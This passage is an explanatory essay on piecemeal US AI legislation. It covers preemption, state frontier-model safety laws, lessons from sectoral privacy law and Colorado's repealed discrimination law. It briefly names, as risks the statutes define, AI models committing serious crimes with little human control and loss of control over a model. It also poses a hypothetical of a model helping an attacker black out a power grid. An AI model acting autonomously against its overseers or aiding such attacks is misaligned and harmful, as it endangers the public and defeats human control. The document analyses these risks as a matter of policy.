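# Piecemeal AI Legislation in the United States and the Frontier Risks It Leaves Uncovered

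## How the United States makes AI law and what counts as a gap

The United States has no general law on artificial intelligence. Congress has passed only narrow laws, chiefly the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. Since May 2026, that act has required online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made "deepfakes", within 48 hours. The states have done most of the lawmaking. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a survey by the startup advocacy group Engine, describes new state rules that year on chatbots, health insurance decisions and digital replicas of people. Three states, California, New York and Illinois, also have laws on "frontier" models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. The result is usually called a patchwork, meaning a set of separately enacted laws that together cover a field unevenly.

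Companies complain that the patchwork costs them too much. Writing for a technology trade association, Jones (2026) warned of "increasingly fragmented requirements" in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* and called for a national approach. Another worry is that many narrow laws can still miss the gravest risks, either because none were written with those risks in mind or because the ones that were all stop at the same point.

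One such risk is that an attacker of modest skill uses a frontier model to find flaws in the control software of a regional power grid, writes the attack with the model's help, and shuts the grid down for two weeks in winter. Hospitals lose power and people die. Hacking is a crime, so prosecutors can charge the attacker if the police find one. A separate question is whether any law would have required anyone to prevent the attack. The company that trained the model might have tested it for this ability or held it back, and an official might have checked. Power outages are among the catastrophes that the frontier laws aim at, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The attack is also technically plausible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by a Washington think tank, describes the alarm in the White House in April 2026 over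 Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own.

Whether a frontier AI risk is left without any law to cover it depends on the wording of a few statutes and on which kinds of American law take precedence over others.

### Statutes, agency rules and executive orders

A federal statute is passed by Congress and binds people and companies throughout the country. A state statute is passed by a state legislature and applies within that state's jurisdiction. The difference matters less for a company that sells software nationwide because, as Engine points out, a company with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

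Federal agencies also write rules. These rules have the force of law and can override state law, but an agency can only write them under a power that Congress has given it by statute. Since Congress has passed no general AI statute, no agency has a general mandate to write rules for AI developers. Agencies that want to act on AI have to use powers that Congress gave them for other purposes, such as controlling exports.

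An executive order exercises the President's authority to direct federal agencies, according to Farmer's *Executive Order on AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations* (2026). The President can order the Justice Department to sue a state, or tell the Commerce Department to attach conditions to a grant where the law allows it. The order cannot by itself cancel a state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", but Congress makes federal statutes, and courts deciding whether a state law must give way look for what Congress intended. An order that carries out a power delegated by Congress can have legal force, but that force comes from the statute, and there is no such general statute on AI. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws therefore left all of them in place (Baker Botts, *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the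 AI Regulatory Landscape*, 2026). It directed agencies to work on lawsuits, guidance and funding conditions.

### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, divides it into express preemption, where the text displaces state law in so many words, and implied preemption, where courts infer the same result. Implied preemption comes in a field and a conflict form, which makes three kinds in practice:

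- Express preemption: a federal statute or regulation contains a clause that displaces state law. The Airline Deregulation Act, for instance, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.
- Field preemption: federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room. Nuclear safety is the standard example.
- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws at once, or the state law stands in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court blocked a state-law claim over a car without an airbag, because a federal safety rule had deliberately left carmakers a choice of restraints.

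*Geier* also shows how hard it is to predict preemption from a statute's text. The federal law in that case had a preemption clause that did not expressly cover the injured driver's claim, but the claim still failed. Courts sometimes presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. But the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies when a statute has an express preemption clause.

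Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI models, so there is no express preemption clause to apply and little federal regulation for a state law to conflict with. A challenger can still argue that the Constitution or older federal legislation invalidates a state law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) identifies this as the administration's first route, with new legislation to follow. Much of the state frontier laws' security depends on Congress not acting, and a single federal act could end it.

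The effect of such an act on state law depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor is a minimum that leaves stricter state rules in force. For example, states may require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage. A federal ceiling bars states from asking for more than the federal rule does. The Federal Meat Inspection Act is a ceiling for slaughterhouses, since states may not add their own requirements for the plants' premises and operations. To build a floor, legislators usually write a savings clause, which limits a statute's preemptive effect by stating that certain categories of state law survive (Duke University, 2022). How much state law survives depends heavily on the clause's exact wording.

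Supporters of broad preemption tend to cite uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies, while opponents cite state experimentation and closer accountability to voters. For the power grid, the more basic question is whether a federal law adds or removes protection. A federal floor can only add it. A federal ceiling can add protection if Congress sets the federal duty higher than the states have set theirs, but it can also take protection away. A federal ban on state AI laws with no federal duty in their place is a ceiling that removes the states' protections and replaces them with nothing.

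### Frontier models, safety frameworks and catastrophic risk

An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. In everyday use, a "frontier model" is one of the most capable models of its time. Legislators need a line that a company can check in advance, so the three state laws use a compute threshold. They cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a model trained with fewer operations could be dangerous and still fall below the threshold. The European Union set a lower threshold and also lets officials designate smaller models, as CSIS notes.

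A safety framework is a document in which a developer describes how it assesses and limits the worst risks of its models, including how it protects the models from theft. The state laws require developers to publish their frameworks, often with parts blacked out. CSIS compared nine frontier bills, codes and voluntary commitments and found the same core elements in all of them: having a framework, publishing it, assessing the risks, and taking measures to reduce them. Companies were already doing much of this before legislators required it, which helps explain why these bills passed and more demanding ones did not.

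The state laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. The lists include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most of the US bills add loss of control over the model.

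A two-week blackout would very likely exceed the numerical threshold. Whether it counts as a catastrophic risk also depends on how each statute words its list, because the law may treat a model that carries out a cyberattack alone differently from one that coaches a human attacker.

### Narrow laws, comprehensive laws and the number of bills

A narrow law regulates a single use of AI or a single harm. Colorado's HB 1139, a typical example, bars health insurers from denying coverage solely on the basis of AI-generated group data. It does not apply to chatbots, hiring or power stations.

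People who call for a "comprehensive" AI law can mean two different things. Some mean a law that covers all or most uses of AI across the economy, on the model of the EU AI Act. Such proposals have become rare in American legislatures. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes them as "even harder to find" in 2026 than in the session before. Others mean a law that puts a full set of duties on frontier developers and leaves out ordinary uses. The closest American attempt was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have bound developers, firms that rent out computing power, and auditors, and it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

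An AI law can be comprehensive in the industries it covers without dealing with frontier risks. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 reached across many industries, but its subject was algorithmic discrimination. The legislature replaced it before it took effect, and even in force it would have done nothing to protect the power grid. The state frontier laws, by contrast, impose several duties on only a handful of companies.

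Lawmakers in 45 states introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills in the 2026 sessions, according to Engine. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports a count by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, along with 28 laws on data centers. The states had enacted 121 AI laws by the same date in 2025 and 159 by the end of that year. The July count is a minimum for 2026, because California's legislature passed more AI bills at the end of its session. The governor had already signed some of them by mid-September, when *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) described them.

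The last full year gives a better idea of what these laws contain. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,208 bills introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted, a somewhat lower total than New York University's for the same year. It sorted the 144 as follows:

| What the 2025 laws do | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes | 67 |
| Put specific mandates on private AI developers or deployers | 28 |
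| Contain no mandate (study groups, permission for tests) | 27 |
| Put mandates on public bodies only | 22 |

Just two of the year's laws, California's and New York's, were safety laws for frontier models.

Trackers report different totals because they define an AI law differently. MultiState includes budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* page. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) uses a stricter test, whether a law has implications for private developers and deployers, and counts only 27 state laws in 14 states from 2023 to 2025. The patchwork is large on any of these counts, but very little of it concerns frontier models.

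### Six questions and two kinds of gap

The number of laws cannot settle whether any of them bears on the grid attack. For that, each law has to answer six questions.

1. Whom does it cover? A law can bind the company that trains a model, the business that builds a product on it, the cloud provider or the user. California's and New York's frontier laws bind developers only.
2. Which risks does it cover? A law on companion chatbots may deal with self-harm and sexual content involving minors, and stop there.
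3. What duty does it impose? Publishing a plan, following the plan, submitting to an outside audit and withholding a dangerous model are very different burdens. A developer can satisfy a duty to publish and still release a model that would help with the attack.
4. Who can act on it, and how? Oregon's chatbot law lets individuals sue, whereas only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new AI law. It also matters whether anyone can stop a release beforehand or can only seek a penalty afterwards.
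5. From when does it apply? Illinois requires third-party audits of frontier developers, but only from 2028.
6. Does it survive preemption? A duty that Congress or a court later removes protects nobody.

A coverage gap is a risk that no law in force requires anyone to prevent or empowers anyone to stop. Gaps arise in two ways, and the difference matters when judging piecemeal lawmaking.

A gap between statutes is a risk that two laws each cover only in part. Suppose a small developer trains a capable model below the compute threshold and sells it as a companion chatbot, and a customer uses it to plan the attack on the grid. The chatbot laws apply to the developer but don't cover hacking, while the frontier laws cover hacking but don't apply to this developer. Each law may be sensible on its own, and the gap exists because they were drafted separately. Broader wording in either law would close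 it, as would a single statute that covered both the developer and the hacking.

A shared gap is a risk or remedy that every statute omits. The power to shut a model down may be one. After the veto of SB 1047, none of the newer frontier bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included a shutdown duty. Large-scale manipulation of the public may be another, because the European rules list it among the risks of frontier models and the American bills do not. More state laws on the same pattern would not close a shared gap, and neither would a federal statute that copied that pattern.

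The piecemeal method helps explain gaps between statutes, and politics helps explain the gaps they share, but the method can also contribute to shared gaps. Drafts of both the California and the New York law required outside audits, and legislators removed the requirement from both before the final versions, apparently through bargaining. One big bill would have faced the same opponents. However, states also borrow wording from one another, as New York did in closely following California's text, so an omission in the first law can be repeated in the next.

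## US privacy law: one statute for each sector

The United States regulates personal data much as it now regulates AI, with no general national law for either. Since 1970, Congress has passed privacy statutes that each cover one industry, kind of data or use, usually after a particular problem became too visible to ignore. Privacy law therefore provides a long record of which gaps this method leaves and how long they last.

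### Why Congress chose one sector at a time

On May 1, 1974, Senator Sam Ervin introduced S. 3418, a general privacy bill that would have bound federal agencies, state and local governments, and any other organization that kept personal information in an information system. It would have required them to collect only the personal information they needed for a proper purpose and to keep it accurate. *Preemption and Privacy* (Schwartz, 2009) describes the bill's general clauses as similar to those of a modern European data protection law. By the end of the year, Congress had narrowed the bill to the Privacy Act of 1974, which regulates only federal agencies.

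Senators doubted that private companies posed much of a threat to privacy outside credit reporting, which a 1970 law already covered, and they wanted fuller hearings before regulating the rest. Schwartz calls this caution about acting broadly under uncertainty "regulatory parsimony". European legislators were just as uncertain about computers in the 1970s but acted anyway, because they thought preventing harm mattered more than the risk of legislating too early. Schwartz attributes the lasting difference between US and European law mainly to these first choices and the habits that followed. Federalism does not explain the difference, since Germany and Canada are also federal but have general privacy laws.

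### Five statutes and where each one stops

In the 1960s credit bureaus sold lenders, insurers and employers files on people who often could not see or correct them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave people access to their files and a way to dispute errors, and it limited the purposes for which anyone could buy a report. It binds "consumer reporting agencies" as well as the companies that use their reports and, since 1996, the companies that supply them with data. In 1970 it was clear which firms were consumer reporting agencies, but Schwartz (2026) points out in *Data Privacy Federalism 3.0* that the category has since blurred. For example, Spokeo, a search engine for people, was not a traditional credit bureau, but the act covered some of its activities. The act generally does not cover a data broker that sells similar profiles purely for marketing.

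Congress passed the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988 in response to a newspaper article. In 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, a Washington weekly published a profile of him based on the 146 films his family had rented. Both his supporters and his opponents in the Senate were outraged. The act forbids a "video tape service provider" from disclosing what a customer has rented or bought, with some exceptions. The original bills also protected library borrowing records, but Congress dropped that part after a subcommittee could not settle how it should work.

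The act's wording was easy to apply to DVDs as well as cassettes, but harder to apply to later technology. Bellia (2009), in *Federalization in Information Privacy Law*, found it unclear whether the act applied to TiVo, whose recorders had access to people's viewing records but did not supply the programs. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that the act does not cover an ordinary cinema visit, even if the cinema's website shows trailers.

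The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) was mainly meant to help workers keep health insurance when they changed jobs and to move insurance claims onto computers. Electronic claims raised privacy concerns, and Congress gave itself three years to write a medical privacy law. It missed the deadline, which left the job to the Department of Health and Human Services. Most organizations had to comply with the department's Privacy Rule from April 2003. The rule covers health insurers, claims clearinghouses, and doctors, hospitals and pharmacies that bill electronically, along with their contractors, but it doesn't cover anyone else who holds the same medical information.

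Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, surveyed children's websites. The FTC found that 89 percent of the sites collected personal information and fewer than one in ten gave parents any form of control. Under the act, a website or online service that is aimed at children, or that knows a user is under 13, needs a parent's consent before it collects that child's data. In 2019 Google paid a $170 million penalty over YouTube, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to the state of New York.

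Congress included privacy rules in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which let banks, insurers and securities firms combine, after consumer groups warned that such mergers would expose customers' personal information. The act requires financial institutions to explain how they share customers' data and to let customers refuse some sharing with outside companies. It does not give customers a right to refuse sharing among companies in the same corporate group. It also does not cover ordinary shops, even those that store large numbers of card numbers. After the retailer TJX disclosed in 2007 that intruders had reached at least 45.7 million card accounts, the FTC had to rely on its general powers.

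All five statutes define whom they cover largely by the kinds of business that held the data when Congress wrote them. Companies that fit none of these definitions now also hold records of people's medical facts, viewing habits and purchases.

### One health fact in three places

Suppose a woman carries a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which raises her risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her hospital has the test result. She has also entered the result in a period-tracking app, and a mail-order testing company has found the variant in her saliva sample.

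HIPAA covers the hospital. The hospital may not give the result to an advertiser without the patient's written authorization, and if the record leaks, it must notify her within 60 days of discovering the breach. The Department of Health and Human Services and her state's attorney general can both penalize it. The department's largest HIPAA penalty was the $16 million that the insurer Anthem paid in 2018 after a data breach. The patient cannot sue under HIPAA.

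HIPAA does not cover a typical period-tracking app, because the company behind it is neither a healthcare provider nor an insurer. The best-known case is Flo, an app with more than 100 million users, which had promised to keep their health data private. According to the FTC, Flo sent Facebook, Google and other companies records of what users did in the app, including records that revealed pregnancies, from 2016 until *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice in February 2019. A settlement the FTC announced on January 13, 2021 required Flo to get consent before sharing health data again and to tell the recipients to destroy what they had. Flo paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act.

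The larger sums came from the users' own lawsuit. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, and a jury found Facebook's owner, Meta, liable under a California eavesdropping law from 1967.

Two years after the Flo settlement, the FTC did obtain a penalty from a health company. GoodRx, which offers discount coupons for prescription drugs, had promised not to share health information with advertisers. The FTC accused it of giving Facebook, Google and others details of users' medicines and conditions. On February 1, 2023, GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which the FTC had issued in 2009 for health records outside HIPAA and had never enforced before. Two FTC commissioners had wanted to apply that rule to Flo. This gap was therefore partly one of enforcement, because the FTC already had a rule that might have covered the app and had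 not used it.

The genetic-testing company is also outside HIPAA if it sells directly to consumers. A 2008 federal law stops health insurers and employers from using the woman's genetic information against her, but not life insurers. The law also doesn't settle what happens to the data if the company fails, as 23andMe did when it filed for bankruptcy on March 23, 2025. The genetic data of about 15 million customers was among 23andMe's most valuable assets, and its privacy policy allowed it to transfer that data in a sale. A coalition of 28 states objected, ranging, Schwartz notes, from Florida and Oklahoma to Minnesota and New York. The drug company Regeneron had bid $256 million, but in June a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won with $305 million. The court approved the sale after the nonprofit promised to honor the existing privacy policy and customers' right to delete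 their data. The outcome may have been acceptable, but customers owed it largely to the winning bidder's promise and to states that intervened at the last moment.

The woman's legal protection depends on who holds the medical fact, even though the fact is the same in all three places and would do the same damage if it got out.

### How the FTC and the states filled gaps late

The FTC brought its first privacy cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in nearly every kind of business but does not mention privacy. From the late 1990s the agency treated a broken privacy policy as deception. An early target was Toysmart, an online toy shop that had promised never to share its customer list but tried to sell it in 2000 as the company went bankrupt. As Bellia describes, the FTC went further in its 2008 complaint against TJX, treating weak data security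 as unfair in itself without citing a broken promise or a specific rule.

Section 5 therefore partly substitutes for a general law, but it has two weaknesses. First, the grounds for a case are limited. A deception case requires a false or misleading claim, so a company that promises little is harder to reach. An unfairness case requires actual or likely substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Second, the FTC also handles mergers and other antitrust matters. Schwartz expected significant underenforcement if it were the only privacy enforcer and individuals could not sue.

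States filled other gaps. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. Forty-four states had followed by early 2009, and the last of the fifty passed its law in 2018. Congress never passed a general equivalent. Reaching every state took sixteen years, a long time for an idea that met little principled opposition. The early laws probably helped people in other states too, since a company that must notify Californians of a breach has trouble hiding it from everyone else.

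California passed the first general state privacy law, the Consumer Privacy Act, in 2018. Twenty-four states now have such a law, up from 20 at the start of 2026, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) lists the additions as Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont. Some counts are one lower, usually because they leave out Florida, whose law mainly covers very large companies.

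These laws typically let people see and delete their data and refuse its sale. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, and a consumer organization graded 19 of the state laws in 2025; eight failed and none earned an A (EPIC, *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws*, 2026). EPIC wants strict rules and its grades reflect that, but the common template, which came from Virginia, leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. By contrast, Washington State's 2023 law on health data outside HIPAA lets individuals sue. A Washington resident who uses a period-tracking app now has much of the protection that Flo's users lacked in 2016, while in many other states she would still depend on the FTC.

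### HIPAA's floor and the CAN-SPAM ceiling

States could add to federal privacy law because Congress had often left them room. HIPAA's Privacy Rule sets a minimum standard. It overrides a state law that is "contrary" to it, meaning that an organization could not comply with both, but leaves stricter state protections in place. In 2023, for example, a federal court in Washington State applied the state's medical records law because it was stricter than HIPAA. The video privacy law also sets a minimum standard. According to Schwartz, preemption hardly came up when Congress wrote it, because most video shops in 1988 were small local businesses that dealt with only one state's law. National companies have much more reason to want a single rule because they operate in many states.

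The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, on unsolicited commercial email, took the opposite approach. In September 2003 California had passed a law, due to take effect on January 1, 2004, that banned advertising emails to Californians unless they had agreed to receive them or had existing business with the sender. Recipients could sue for $1,000 per message. President Bush signed CAN-SPAM on December 16, and it took effect on the day the California law would have. It allows a company to email anyone until the recipient opts out. Regulators and internet providers can sue under it, but ordinary recipients cannot. It preempts state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception", so California could still punish deceptive spam but lost its consent rule before anyone could use it.

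That was the second time in a month that Congress had overridden a new California law. Earlier in December, an amendment to the Fair Credit Reporting Act had cancelled part of a California law that let bank customers refuse some sharing of their data among affiliated companies. The same amendment also added useful protections against identity theft.

When federal law sets only a floor, Bellia notes, a state can try a higher standard and show whether it works. A single national standard also removes that source of information. Nobody found out whether California's consent rule would have reduced spam or, because most of the worst spammers ignored the law anyway, merely hurt honest advertisers.

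### Why general federal bills keep failing

Two disputes have blocked a general federal privacy law: whether it should override stricter state laws, and whether individuals should be able to sue. Both already appeared in rival Senate drafts described in *Federal privacy preemption and informed consideration of existing and future state laws* (2020). Senator Roger Wicker, a Republican, proposed replacing state laws entirely, while a bill by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, allowed private lawsuits.

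The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, with listed exceptions, and let individuals sue after a two-year delay. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, but the full House never voted on it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected that it did not guarantee the protections her home state of California already had, and Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought its enforcement too weak.

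Cantwell then negotiated a new bill with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee. Their American Privacy Rights Act, released in April 2024, would have broadly preempted state law and let people sue without the two-year wait. House Republican leaders opposed the right to sue, and California officials opposed the preemption. Civil rights groups withdrew their support when a revised version dropped the rules on discrimination and algorithm testing. The committee cancelled its vote on June 27, 2024, shortly before the meeting.

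Large companies and legislators from states with strong privacy laws have each had reason to prefer no federal law to the one the other side wanted. The companies wanted a federal statute mainly to escape the variety of state rules, and in 2006 eBay's chief executive, Meg Whitman, told Congress that a federal law without preemption could make matters worse. The legislators could have lost their states' stronger protections under a law that preempted them. Schwartz observes that every new state law has made a federal one harder to pass.

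The latest proposal for a general federal privacy law, the Republican-led SECURE Data Act, had a House hearing on June 3, 2026. Supporters called it a sensible extension of existing state laws, and opponents said it favored companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. Rinehart (2026), in *A Federal Privacy Law Must Face the Tradeoffs*, argues that the real fight has always been over federalism, and quotes Democrat Frank Pallone's demand that a federal law "not set a weak ceiling". The country still has no such law. Some of the legislative activity since the hearing has concerned children, a subject Congress first took up in 1998. In September, a House subcommittee postponed a proposed social media ban for children and advanced a parental consent requirement, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data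 consent mandate* (2026).

### Is one general law better?

Schwartz argued in 2009 that Congress should not pass a general privacy law that overrides the states. He granted that a general law can cover a new technology that falls between sectoral definitions, and that it treats competing companies alike when only one of them falls under a sectoral law. He weighed these advantages against the burden of another layer of rules, the danger of acting broadly under uncertainty, and ossification, in which a large statute becomes nearly impossible to amend as technology changes. He thought the case was close for a general law that only filled gaps and left stricter rules alone. But he expected industry to block any law without strong preemption, and strong preemption would stop the states from experimenting.

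Bellia, replying to Schwartz in the same journal, agreed that Congress should not pass a single law that both erased the sectoral laws and blocked stricter state rules. Unlike Schwartz, she saw a federal baseline beneath them as largely harmless and often useful. She thought he gave the states too much credit as innovators. Congress had acted first on stored electronic communications and drivers' records, and many states then copied the federal text with small changes. She also did not accept that only broad laws ossify. The federal law on electronic communications, a sectoral statute from 1986, was hard to amend until after the attacks of September 11, 2001. She suggested designing laws that can develop, for instance by letting individuals sue and courts work out the details.

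The Flo case supports Bellia's argument for a baseline federal privacy law. A general duty not to disclose sensitive data without consent would have covered the app from its first day, whatever kind of company ran it. But the record favors Schwartz on preemption. Bellia thought the case for federal regulation was stronger than he did, even where a single national standard would displace state law, partly because one state's rules can raise costs for customers across the country. If Congress had passed a general law in 2009 that barred states from going further, California could hardly have passed its 2018 act, and Washington probably could not have passed its health data law.

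In 2009, Schwartz predicted that state laws would drive companies to seek relief from Washington, a pattern scholars call "defensive preemption", and that Congress would therefore keep passing new sectoral statutes. In 2026, he finds that Congress has passed almost none. He suggests that technology companies may have learned to live with state law, or that bills can be blocked at so many points in Congress that only those with overwhelming support pass.

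His fallback proposals have held up better. If Congress must preempt, he wrote in 2009, it could let one state with expertise and a large market keep its own standard, as the Clean Air Act does for California's car emissions. It could also make preemption expire after ten years. The second idea has a precedent in the Fair Credit Reporting Act, where some of the preemption clauses were due to lapse in 2004. Industry had to bargain as that date approached, which helped produce the identity theft protections of 2003. Congress then gave up that leverage by making the preemption permanent.

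### How far the analogy reaches

Gaps can form in AI law the same way they do in privacy law. A law that covers hospitals misses an app with the same data, and a law that covers developers above a compute threshold can miss a smaller developer whose model is capable of the same attack. The politics are also similar, including the dispute over whether federal law should override state law, which the frontier AI bills now before Congress raise again.

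Privacy law is a weaker guide to whether gaps are tolerable. Schwartz quotes the German scholar Spiros Simitis, who described data regulation as a "constant learning process". Legislators can learn from privacy failures because there are many of them and most are survivable. Flo's conduct began in 2016, the press exposed it in 2019, the FTC acted in 2021, and Washington State passed its health data law in 2023. Many people were wronged during those seven years, but the later rules could still protect them and others. If an attacker used a frontier model to black out a regional power grid in winter, a better law seven years later would not help the people who died in the first week. The Bork episode is a poor model for the same reason, because Congress acted quickly only after a vivid harm had occurred, and the first such harm from a catastrophic risk may be the catastrophe itself.

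This contrast has exceptions. Some privacy harms are permanent, such as the leak of a person's genome, which cannot be replaced the way a stolen card number can. Bellia also points out that people cannot easily predict how a disclosure will harm them, because later technology may combine their data in new ways. And warning signs such as failed safety tests, thefts of model weights or small attacks may come before a frontier AI disaster, and legislators could learn from them if someone has a duty to report them. Still, the privacy comparison is more useful for AI harms that are frequent and limited, such as deepfakes or biased hiring tools, than for those with the largest possible death tolls.

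The number of companies also matters, and it may make a patchwork work better for frontier AI than it did for privacy. Privacy law has to cover a vast range of businesses, from hospitals to toy shops, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and one large state can change how all of them behave. Bellia illustrates this effect with California's 2003 law on website privacy policies, which became a national standard in practice because any site with a national audience had to meet it. The lack of a frontier law in 47 states may therefore matter much less than the lack of a general privacy law in 26, which leaves millions of people with less protection. But relying on a few state laws also makes frontier rules fragile. In 2003 Congress cancelled California's consent rule for spam with a single clause, and a similar clause today would need to override only three state frontier laws.

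## Laws on single uses of AI, and the repeal of Colorado's broad law

Like the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988, most American AI laws responded to a particular harm that the press had reported. Such laws can attract very little opposition. The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but repealed it two years later, before it had applied to anyone.

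### Four laws on particular harms

Sexual images and children's use of chatbots are two of the most common subjects. The four laws below cover both, along with several kinds of deliberate misuse.

| Law | Harm | Who has the duty | Main duty | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal, 2025) | Intimate images published without consent, real or AI-made | People who publish them, and platforms that host users' posts | Do not publish; platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor; FTC penalties for platforms | May 2025 for publishers, May 2026 for platforms |
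| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Fake nude images of real people | Providers of "nudification" tools | Do not offer the technology | $500,000 per violation | August 1, 2026 |
| California SB 243 (2025) | Self-harm, and sexual content shown to minors | Operators of companion chatbots | Adopt a suicide-prevention protocol and added protections for minors | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 1, 2026 |
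| Texas TRAIGA (2025) | Deliberate misuse of AI, including for crime and discrimination | Developers and deployers | Do not build or use AI for the banned purposes | $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not | January 1, 2026 |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act arose partly from the case of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. In 2023 a classmate used AI to make nude pictures of her, and Snapchat took about nine months to remove them, acting only after Senator Ted Cruz's office called. The act makes it a crime to knowingly post such an image and requires the platform to remove it and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The company whose model made the image has no duty under the act unless it also runs the platform.

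That left a gap, which some women in Minnesota discovered in 2024. A man they knew had used a website to make fake nude pictures of them and dozens of others. He had apparently not published the pictures, so laws against publishing them did not help. Minnesota responded by banning the technology. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page from a site that tracks lawsuits against state AI laws, describes it as software that generates a realistic "intimate part" missing from the original image. The ban matters to general-purpose AI companies as well as specialized websites, and Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to stop it.

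California passed its chatbot law after teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves. Operators must have a protocol to keep a companion chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Other states that passed chatbot restrictions in 2026 include Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News that June.

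Despite its broad name, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) is mostly a list of bans that depend on intent. Companies may not develop or deploy AI with the aim of encouraging self-harm or crime, discriminating unlawfully, or producing child sexual abuse material. An employer whose hiring software rejects more women than men does not violate the act on that basis alone, because the act requires proof that the employer meant to discriminate. The state attorney general enforces the act and must give a company 60 days to fix a problem before taking action.

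### Colorado's broad law and its repeal

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 aimed to prevent discrimination by AI, including discrimination that nobody intended. The bill passed four weeks after its introduction, by 41 votes to 22 in the House, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. National Law Review called Colorado the first state to enact broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI.

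The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, defined as those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person. A decision was consequential if it concerned education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

Suppose a large landlord uses software to score apartment applicants. Under the 2024 act, the landlord and the software company would have had to use reasonable care to protect applicants from discrimination. The software company would have had to tell the landlord about the system's known limits and how it had tested for bias. The landlord would have had to run a risk management program and assess the system at least once a year. A rejected applicant could have demanded the main reasons, corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human if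 technically feasible. If the landlord discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of the act, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), courts would have presumed that a company used reasonable care if it had followed the listed steps.

Polis told legislators that he was signing the law "with reservations" and urged them to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. CFO Dive reported that he and other state officials worried about its effects on innovation and competition. The legislature failed to agree on a revision in its regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, it moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, because companies said they could not be ready in time, according to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer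 Protection Bill into Law* (2024, later updated).

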